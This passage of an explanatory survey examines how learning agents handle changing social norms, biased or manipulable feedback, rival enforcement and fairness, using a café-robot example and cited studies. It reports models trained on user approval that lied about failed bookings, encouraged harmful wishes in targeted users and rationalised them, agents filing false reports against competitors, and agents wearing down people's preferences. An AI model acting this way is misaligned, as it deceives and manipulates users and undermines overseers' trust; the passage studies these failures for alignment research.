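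When a norm changes, the steps stored in the replay buffer still record accurately where everyone stood, and only their rewards are wrong. In that respect, a norm change is easier to repair than a change in the environment's dynamics, which makes the recorded transitions themselves out of date. If a violation specification supplied the rewards, the designer can recompute them all with a new specification, provided the buffer holds the labels it needs. This doesn't work if the rewards came from customers' glares, because nobody knows how those customers would have reacted under the new norm.

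### How much to remember

Suppose the barista rates each visit on which the robot queues, giving 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. After 100 approvals, the café switches to phone orders, and every later rating is 0. If the robot averages all its ratings, its estimate after *n* disapprovals is 100/(100 + *n*), which falls below one half only at the 101st disapproval. After 1,000 approvals, it would take 1,001 disapprovals.

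A robot with a fixed step size λ instead moves its estimate *v* part of the way towards each new rating *x*:

$$v\leftarrow v+\lambda(x-v)$$

With λ = 0.1, an estimate that starts at 1 falls to 0.9ⁿ after *n* consecutive disapprovals. It is about 0.53 after six and 0.48 after seven, so seven are enough to bring it below 0.5, however many approvals came before.

The price is permanent noise. If individual ratings are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the estimate settles at

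$$\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\,\sigma^2$$

and more experience does not reduce it. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, part of a manual for software that monitors industrial processes, uses the square root of this expression to set the limits outside which a process has probably drifted. If the barista approves of queueing 80% of the time, σ² is 0.16, and the estimate typically strays by about 0.09. An average of 100 ratings strays by only 0.04. When approval is closer to even, noise can change the robot's behaviour. At 60% approval, the fast estimate would be below one half roughly a fifth of the time, with no change in the norm.

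An estimate updated with a step size of 0.02 is about as noisy as an average of 100 ratings, but after the norm reverses, it takes 35 disapprovals to reverse the estimate and 101 to reverse the average. The estimate adapts faster because it gives older ratings less weight than recent ones. If the norm stays the same, the running average does better because it keeps getting more accurate as ratings accumulate.

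Yang, Thompson and Konidaris give a formula for the best weight on the old observations when the true value has shifted by a known amount *M*:

$$\beta^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n_{\text{new}}}{M^2+\sigma^2/n_{\text{old}}+\sigma^2/n_{\text{new}}}$$

If a robot has 100 ratings from before a norm changed and 10 from after, the weight it should give the old ones depends on how much approval has changed. If approval has fallen from 55% to 45%, the old ratings should get about 66% of the weight. If it has fallen from 90% to 10%, they should get about 1%. A running average gives them 91% in both cases, which would be right only if approval hadn't changed. But the robot has to rely on the same 10 new ratings to estimate the size of the change.

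No step size helps an agent learn about a change that produces no feedback. If the café abandons its queue and nobody minds who goes first, a robot that still queues will receive no complaints. It can learn that it no longer has to queue only by pushing in or by watching someone else do so. A new ban is easier to discover because the robot's old behaviour starts to draw objections.

### Changing the rule without starting again

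The most direct remedy is to correct the reward and retrain the agent. This can produce a policy that fits the new norm, but someone first has to notice the change and specify it, and the agent keeps following the old norm in the meantime. Training is also slow, which is a problem when norms change often. Each Pac-Man policy in Neufeld's experiments took hours to train, not counting the search for suitable penalties.

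The ordered restraining bolt, which learns a separate value function for each norm, can avoid some of this work. Neufeld and colleagues let the agent choose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\sum_i r_i\,f_i(t)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

where *fᵢ*(*t*) is 1 while norm *i* is in force and 0 while it is suspended. The designer may have to recompute the penalties *rᵢ* after a switch, but can reuse the expensive calculation of the convex hull. In their test, a merchant was forbidden to cut wood, and a permission to cut it when it had none came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second, and then left the rest alone.

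This switch can only turn on norms that the agent has already learned, and turning one off may not have much effect. A value function estimates the reward the agent will get if it takes one action and then returns to its trained policy. Suppose the café robot learned its values while queueing, and the owner then suspends the queueing norm. Queueing is worth 6 points. A step towards the counter is valued at only 5.8, because the estimate includes stepping back and then queueing. The robot therefore still queues, and would need more training to learn to go straight to the counter. The merchant did not have this problem, since cutting a tree takes a single action.

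An agent that uses Bayesian rule inference doesn't need a designer to announce the change, because it infers the norm from what people do. But when Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan kept replacing older agents with newcomers, the community gradually lost duties specific to a role, even though nobody had changed those norms. A newcomer often had only one agent to learn its duties from. Agents also drew a fresh sample of norms to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway.

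The experiment did not include a deliberate rule change, and the method would respond to one slowly because it treats the norm as fixed and accumulates evidence without limit. In the earlier café example, a customer queues with a probability of 0.88 if there is a norm and 0.047 if there isn't. A robot that has seen 100 customers queue would have to see 140 push in before its belief in the norm fell below one half, so it would adapt even more slowly than the running average.

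The robot could avoid this by assuming a 1% chance that the norm appears or disappears between customers, which would keep its belief from getting so close to certainty. If three customers in a row then pushed in, its belief that the norm holds would fall to about 0.14. Three rude customers would have the same effect if the norm still held, but under these assumptions any given three would all push in only about once in 600 times.

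### Incentives that adjust to the stakes

Altmann and colleagues deal with changes in the size of rewards using DRIVE, a method in which agents adjust each other's rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that figure. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour that has been exploited gains what the exploiter loses.

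Suppose a delivery robot that keeps pushing in front of another earns 9 points, while the robot it delays by ten steps averages 5. The reply is 5 − 9 = −4, so the first robot ends up with 5 points and the second with 9. The first robot would have earned 6 by queueing. If the owner doubles the time penalty, the two robots earn 8 and 0 before the exchange, and the one that pushes in ends up with 0 instead of the 2 it would get by queueing. A fixed penalty of 5 would have left it with 3, which is more than it would get by queueing.

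Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in four games where cooperation conflicts with self-interest, while rewards grew steadily, shrank, jumped or fluctuated. Cooperation persisted when rewards grew, shrank or jumped, and dipped briefly when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. With a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, much of the cooperation disappeared in nearly every case.

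These changes altered the rewards but preserved their ranking, so mutual cooperation was always better than mutual defection. But the ranking reverses when a café replaces its queue with phone orders. DRIVE also relies on agents to report their rewards truthfully, and a false report can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. DRIVE is less suited to a robot among customers, who don't report rewards to it, than to a group of robots whose task has become more urgent.

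### Editing a written rule

When an agent runs on a language model, its owner can put the norm in its instructions and edit it in a minute. *NormGym* found that strong models largely follow norms once someone states them. In the crossing game between a pedestrian and a car, Yang and colleagues gave the same social principles to a language model in its prompt and to a reinforcement learning agent in its reward, and the two performed comparably. Neither experiment changed a norm partway, but the results suggest that a written rule can sometimes replace a reward term and avoid the retraining.

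Editing the instruction, like retraining, depends on someone noticing that the norm has changed. The model may also fail to apply the new instruction. Zhao and colleagues told models not to cut in line, and the models waited their turn in only 32% of trials. A model that saw thousands of queues under the old norm during training may also gradually revert to that norm. A proper test of an edited instruction has the model follow the old one for some time before the edit.

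### Brennan, Lo and Zhao's model

Agents can also keep learning from whatever their environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues study this in a population of copies of one agent, facing the same situation at the same time. Each copy either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards the same choice for every copy. Each copy that made that choice produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

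Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it succeeds 80% of the time. But if all the copies do so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share *f* of them choose the task, the long-run growth rate is

$$\log m+0.8\log f+0.2\log(1-f)$$

which is highest at *f* = 0.8. Each copy then succeeds only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but the population grows as fast as it can.

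This result holds only if the copies succeed or fail together. If each robot in a chain of cafés were judged by different customers, good and bad luck would average out, and always making the more popular choice would be best. Even when the result holds, a café owner might not want one robot in five to behave differently as insurance. For norms that people never want broken, the best share of violations is zero under both standards.

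Agents that weigh the task and the rule with fixed weights cannot reach this standard everywhere. In the model they choose the task with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_T u_T-\theta_C u_C)}}$$

where *u* with the subscript *T* or *C* is how much is at stake for the task or for conduct, and θ is the corresponding weight. With any positive weight on the task, high enough stakes can therefore buy a violation. If the weight is zero, the agent never chooses the task more than half the time, even where people almost always want it.

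Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never reward the task. The best fixed weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With these weights and conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent breaks the rule more than half the time when the task's stakes exceed 2.98 × 2.5 / 2.18 ≈ 3.4.

The alternative is an agent that counts how often the environment rewards the task in each situation. If it has met a situation *n* times and the task was rewarded *k* times, it chooses the task with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This probability converges to the frequency with which people reward the task. The formula does not include the stakes, so making a task more valuable does not make the agent more likely to break the norm. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the counting agent lost only about a fifteenth as much growth as the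 agent with the best fixed weights. However, it still broke the rule more often than that agent in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task.

### When later training rewards only the task

Developers may train such an agent further with an automatic scorer that checks only whether it finished the task. If the agent has met a situation *h* times among people who always rewarded following the rule, and then *n* times with the scorer, it breaks the rule with probability (*n* + 1)/(*h* + *n* + 2). This probability reaches one half when *n* = *h*. If an evaluator checks one copy of the agent at each encounter, the first violation typically comes much sooner, after about √(2*h* ln 2) encounters with the scorer.

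| Memory | Earlier encounters with people | Task-only encounters until half the copies break the rule | Until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Step size 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Step size 0.1 | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Long training among people therefore protects the counting agent's general tendency much better than it prevents isolated violations. It offers hardly any protection to an agent with a step size of 0.1, because seven encounters are enough to reverse what that agent learned. The café robot adapted to phone orders in the same number of encounters.

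Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict which choice the environment would reward. Some networks trained on their whole history and others only on the newest observation. One group trained for 20,000 generations with people, then 3,000 with the task-only scorer. Another trained for 2,000 task-only generations, then 20,000 with people. The table covers the situations where people never reward the task.

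| Learner | Violations when task-only training came second | Violations when task-only training came first |
|---|---|---|
| Counting agent | 13% | Still about 10% after 20,000 generations with people |
| Network with its whole history | 12% | Still about 10% after 20,000 generations with people |
| Network with only the newest observation | Over 99% | Below 10% within about 30 generations with people |

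The training target also mattered. A network trained to repeat its own rewarded actions, with access to its whole history, followed the rule throughout the task-only phase. But when the researchers raised the task's stakes to twice the highest level in training, it chose the task 69% of the time, so following the rule through later training evidently did not guarantee following it at higher stakes.

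The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units. Brennan and colleagues also assume that agents recognise each situation and correctly observe which choice the environment rewarded. They leave open whether language models behave the same way.

### Adapting and unlearning

An agent that can adapt to a new norm can also unlearn a good one. The network with no stored history unlearned bad conduct within about 30 generations, but it also unlearned good conduct within 50. If queueing is no longer rewarded, an agent that learns only from rewards cannot distinguish a change in the café's custom from an engineer's decision to reward only speed.

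Remembering all past feedback is safer only if the earliest feedback was good. Brennan and colleagues prove that, whatever the environment does, the counting agent does nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed choice in hindsight. This guarantee helps little when the norm reverses, because the best fixed choice can itself be poor. For 100 approvals followed by 100 disapprovals, it is to queue half the time, which is wrong in both periods.

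A designer can also build the rule in, as a prohibition or as a very strong initial belief. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts as if it had already seen people reward the rule 10,000 times. After 100 real encounters with people, it would take about 10,100 task-only encounters to reverse its behaviour. But if people want the task done in 5% of cases, a deployment of 100 such copies has a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 encounters, compared with 92% for copies without the strong belief. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibitions where the designer is sure that people never want the task done. If the norm could change, the designer must also be sure that people won't want it done in the future. It may be reasonable to assume this about stealing other people's drinks, but not about queueing at a counter.

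Giving the robot more information can ease this dilemma, although a better step size cannot. The robot could keep separate records for the café and the engineers' laboratory, so that a week of speed tests would not affect how it treats customers. But it would have to recognise which place it was in, and its behaviour in the laboratory would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in the café.

The robot could also use a fast memory to detect changes and a slow one to decide what to do. With 80% approval, a step size of 0.1 and an alarm limit three standard deviations below the average, five disapprovals in a row would set off the alarm. The robot could then keep queuing and ask the barista whether the rule had changed. Brennan and colleagues' model does not include this option.

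### A test that could rank the designs

The evidence so far cannot show which design adapts best to changing norms, because each one faced a different kind of change. DRIVE faced rescaled rewards, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents faced turnover, and the merchant faced a scheduled permission. *NormGym* leaves changing norms to future work. Brennan and colleagues propose training a language model with human feedback and then task-only scoring, and also in the reverse order, with and without its earlier experience. This experiment would show how easily each kind of training undoes the other, but not whether an agent can distinguish a new norm from bad training.

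A fuller test could put all the designs in the same simulated community, with invented norms, and change something halfway through without telling them:

- The community reverses the norm for good.
- It reverses the norm and later restores it.
- Members keep following the norm but stop punishing violations.
- A scorer that rewards only the task replaces the community's feedback for a while.
- Nothing changes.

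Each agent would need two scores, one for how soon it follows a norm that has really changed and one for how often it breaks a norm that is still in force. The first score alone would favor the most forgetful agent. All the agents should see the same events. A language model whose instructions someone edits when the norm changes would serve as an upper limit, while a second copy of the model would have to revise its own written rule from what it observes.

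If an agent that expects occasional changes did well on both scores, much of the conflict between remembering a norm and adapting quickly would come from crude averaging, and better inference could reduce it. But if every agent that adapted quickly to the real reversal also dropped the norm when scored only on the task, designers would have to decide whose feedback is allowed to change a norm.

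## When the people giving feedback are biased or can be influenced

A designer needs to know whether feedback reflects a norm before deciding whose feedback may change it. Suppose ten customers rate the café robot after each visit. Two are honest and take off 5 points when it pushes in. The other eight are friends of the owner and say whatever it does is fine. The average penalty for pushing in is then only 1 point, so the robot earns 9 − 1 = 8 by pushing in and 6 by queueing.

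### When most evaluators flatter

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, model this problem as a Social MDP, a Markov decision process in which the agent never sees the true reward *R*\*. It sees only the reports of several evaluators. Evaluator *m* reports

$$r^{(m)}=R^*(s,a)+b_m(s,a)+\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise that averages out to zero and *bₘ* is the evaluator's systematic bias. Truthful evaluators have almost no bias. Sycophantic ones reward whatever fits the agent's existing leanings, and adversarial ones penalise what is actually good, as lazy annotators do when they reward shortcuts.

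Averaging over more evaluators removes the noise but not a bias that most of them share. In the café, the average penalty is 5 points times the share of honest customers, so the robot queues only if more than 60% are honest. With the median penalty, it queues if more than half are honest. The Dawid-Skene method (1979) estimates each rater's reliability from how well the ratings agree, so here it would give more weight to the eight friends' ratings than to those of the two honest customers.

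More training does not help either. An agent that learns to maximise feedback will eventually choose the most popular action almost every time. If that action is worse than the best one by Δ in true reward, the agent's total loss after *T* steps is roughly *T*Δ. Ghasemi and Crowley call this lasting gap between the learned and true objectives "objective decoupling".

Their remedy is to audit the evaluators with occasional checks on things the agent can verify for itself, such as safety violations. On a random 10% of steps in their experiments, the agent looked up a trusted value *z* and multiplied each evaluator's weight by

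$$e^{-\eta\,|r^{(m)}-z|}$$

It then rescaled the weights to add up to 1 and used the weighted average of the reports as its reward. Suppose the café robot bumps into someone, which its sensors detect and its designer has valued at −10. The honest customers report −10 and the friends report 0. With η = 0.5, each friend's weight shrinks to 0.7% of its previous value, and the friends' joint share falls from 80% to under 3%. The robot now loses almost 4.9 points for pushing in, so it queues, even though the check didn't involve queues.

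In a small grid world, 80% of evaluators praised a worthless square and understated the danger of lava. Checks on the lava showed that these evaluators were unreliable, so the agent also ignored their praise for the square. Agents that used the mean or median of the reports headed for the worthless square. In a simpler test with ten options, Dawid-Skene did very well when 20% of evaluators were biased but failed once biased evaluators became a majority. The audited agent still found the best option when 80% were biased.

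A third test, with a simulated hopping robot whose evaluators mostly penalised movement, is weaker evidence. The audited agent learned to hop, but the paper's list of settings gives the true reward as the check, and a designer who had the true reward would have little need for evaluators. No method worked when all the evaluators were biased. Because the weights always add up to 1, the audit can show that some evaluators are more reliable than others, but not that all of them are unreliable.

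The method also assumes that biased evaluators do worse on the checks than truthful ones. Friends of the owner who reported every collision accurately but excused queue-jumping would keep their influence. Ghasemi and Crowley consider their reliance on hand-designed checks the main limitation. For social norms, it also isn't clear what the true reward would be. If eight out of ten customers sincerely don't mind queue-jumping, the café may have no norm against it.

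Even honest feedback depends on how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which rewording the question significantly changed people's preferences between paths, though not in the direction the researchers intended.

### Approval that the agent can change

The robot can also change what its evaluators think. Suppose customers take off 5 points each of the first four times it pushes in, then get used to it and stop. Over those four visits the robot earns 16 points, compared with 24 for queueing. After that, it earns 9 points a visit by pushing in, compared with 6 for queueing. After seven visits it has 43 points, compared with 42 for queueing. A robot trained to maximise its total over seven or more visits therefore does best to keep pushing in until customers stop taking off points, and to continue afterwards.

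*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later exposure at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's approval at each moment, the second exposure recovers the loss and the third puts the system ahead. With a horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is always to influence him. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement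 learning on clicks have much the same objective.

The designer could instead judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the system will try to keep him that way. This approach can also make people unhappy by giving them what they first wanted. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

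Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections entirely |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them change for the better, and can still reward influence |
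| The person at each moment, with any influence on their preferences forbidden | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

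The designer cannot tell from the rewards alone which influence is acceptable. Suppose customers at first object when the robot lets wheelchair users go ahead, and later come to approve. The rewards could be identical to those of the robot that wore people down about queue-jumping, so the designer has to judge which change was for the better.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations about personal problems, a model learned to encourage harmful wishes when the user would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users would reward this, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

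The remedies helped only partly. In a booking task, a model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but began to steer users away from booking at all. These models mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm much, so the experiments provide little evidence about models gradually changing people's preferences.

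Later work disagrees about how to respond. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably shape preferences, so designers should govern that influence by limiting it both in each interaction and in total. The total limit matters because a robot could wear customers down in steps too small to notice. But enforcing either limit requires estimating how customers would have changed without the robot. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) similarly argues that a system should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and disregard others, which requires knowing what caused each change.

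Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to their past values. In their mathematical model, a person's values move towards society's current norms at rate *w* and towards the assistant's picture of them at rate α. The assistant updates that picture at rate λ. If norms drift steadily, the person lags behind by

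$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\ \text{steps}$$

With *w* = 0.05, the lag is 20 steps without an assistant and 40 steps with an assistant whose α and λ are both 0.1. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40. People in the model keep using an assistant as long as its picture of them seems accurate, even if they and the picture are both out of date. Flattery makes an outdated picture harder to notice.

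The model shows why freezing the reward at people's initial preferences isn't a neutral choice. However, it assumes that the assistant only pulls people towards their past, and that society's current norms are always the best ones to hold. Slowing the spread of a bad norm therefore can't count as a benefit in this model.

### Rivals who enforce the norm

Feedback can also come from other agents, who may gain by punishing a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated language-model agents that marketed products, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half were compliant. The rest had either been fine-tuned on unrelated bad data, such as insecure code, or been instructed to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest mechanism every report removed its target.

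In marketing and in the chatbot competition, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to. Compliant agents were eliminated almost as quickly as noncompliant ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, probably because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms. In one, a small language model checked every report. Another also removed anyone whose report failed the check. The last two gave each agent a reliability score and checked a target only once the combined scores of those reporting it were high enough. The stricter of these, with escalating penalties, used the score

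$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\cdots+f)}$$

where *v* is the number of reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets the severity. Every agent starts at 2/3. After ten reports of each kind, with *k* = 3, its score is 12/178 ≈ 0.07. If good and bad reports counted equally, it would still be 12/23 ≈ 0.52, so an agent could keep its influence by mixing true reports with false ones.

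The table shows how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing compliant agents when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters who fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
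| Reliability score, equal counting | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The mechanism with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removing unreliable reporters worked best against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also punished honest mistakes. Among the chatbots in the table, it did worse than chance. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a capable adversary might target the model that checks the reports, a case their experiments did not cover.

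False reports do more damage when agents learn from sanctions. If rival delivery robots complained about the café robot even when it queued, they would teach it that queueing is wrong. As with a faulty labelling function, enough false complaints would make pushing in earn the robot more reward than queueing.

Enforcement may be necessary. In *Learning to Behave*, Bojja and E (2026) found that stating norms to language-model agents in a simulated market did little to change their behavior, but adding probabilistic enforcement increased compliance.

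### Whose norms count

An audit can catch customers who lie about collisions, and a reliability score can catch rivals who invent violations. Neither can catch an unfair norm that people report honestly. Suppose the same ten customers come to the café every morning in random order. Two are students, and the other eight expect students to let everybody else go first. Each order takes 4 steps, so over many mornings the average times until people get their coffee are:

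| Custom | The eight | The two students | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 22 steps | 22 steps | 22 steps |
| Students last | 18 steps | 38 steps | 22 steps |

A robot that learns from the majority's reactions will push in front of students. Counting everyone's time equally would not stop it, because the average wait is the same under both customs.

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) object that agents which learn norms from existing behaviour treat what people do as what they ought to do. They cite the methods of Guo and colleagues and of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan as examples. Their own agents apply maximin, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which ranks arrangements by how well off the worst-off person is. Each agent gives itself a reward of +0.4 when it improves the lowest well-being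 in the group, and −0.4 when it could have done so but did not.

In a test of this, four agents grew berries on unequal plots and could throw berries to each other. The maximin agents got smaller rewards for eating and foraging, to keep the comparison fair.

| Average over 2,000 runs | Ordinary agents | Maximin agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
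| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The maximin agents more often developed norms of sharing, such as throwing berries when they were healthy and a neighbour was not. The worst-off did better, as expected, since the agents earned reward for that, but the gain in total well-being was not guaranteed. All the agents in a group used the same principle, and no unfair norm existed beforehand, so the experiment does not show what one fair-minded robot could do in a café where the other customers expect students to wait.

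The designer also has to decide whether to apply maximin to a single morning or to many. On any single morning, someone has to be last and waits 40 steps under either custom, so maximin gives no reason against putting a student there. It does so only if the designer compares people's average waits over many mornings. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that ethical principles can conflict and sometimes give unintuitive results, and that a reward for fairness can be weighed against other rewards.

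These difficulties are part of the case for deferring to the community. A manufacturer that built its preferred principle into a robot would impose it on every café that bought the robot, including those whose customers had good reasons for doing things differently. Many norms are also arbitrary, such as which side of the counter a line forms on, and can't be derived from a theory of justice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests another way to avoid majority rule, but people sharing a queue need a common rule even if their preferences differ.

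The argument for an outside standard is that we can't use approval to detect an injustice that most people approve of. Deferring to approval also becomes circular once agents can change what people approve of. For example, a robot could wear its customers down until they accept queue-jumping, and its queue-jumping would then comply with local custom.

A designer can let the community settle most questions and use an outside standard only to set limits, for example by forbidding the robot to treat any group of customers worse than the rest. The designer then has to justify a few limits instead of a complete theory of fairness. But the limits will sometimes conflict with the community's norms, and someone has to decide whether the robot or the norm should change.

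*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for conflicts between values and norms. These can arise when a norm outlives its purpose, as a vaccination requirement does once a pandemic is over, or when it fails a minority, such as lung patients whose colleagues don't wear masks. The organisation can revise the norm, or its members can reconsider their values. High compliance doesn't reliably show which is needed, because people may comply out of fear. Ajmeri and colleagues think some disobedience may be desirable, and propose that members test a norm's boundaries by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why.

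They have not yet tested these ideas, and leaving such violations to a trained agent's judgement would be risky. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained on user approval almost always justified harmful advice in its reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being. A robot that had learned to push in might likewise explain that it was protesting against an unfair queue. It would be safer for the robot to leave the students' places alone, tell the owner why, and let the people in the café, including the students, decide whether to change the custom.
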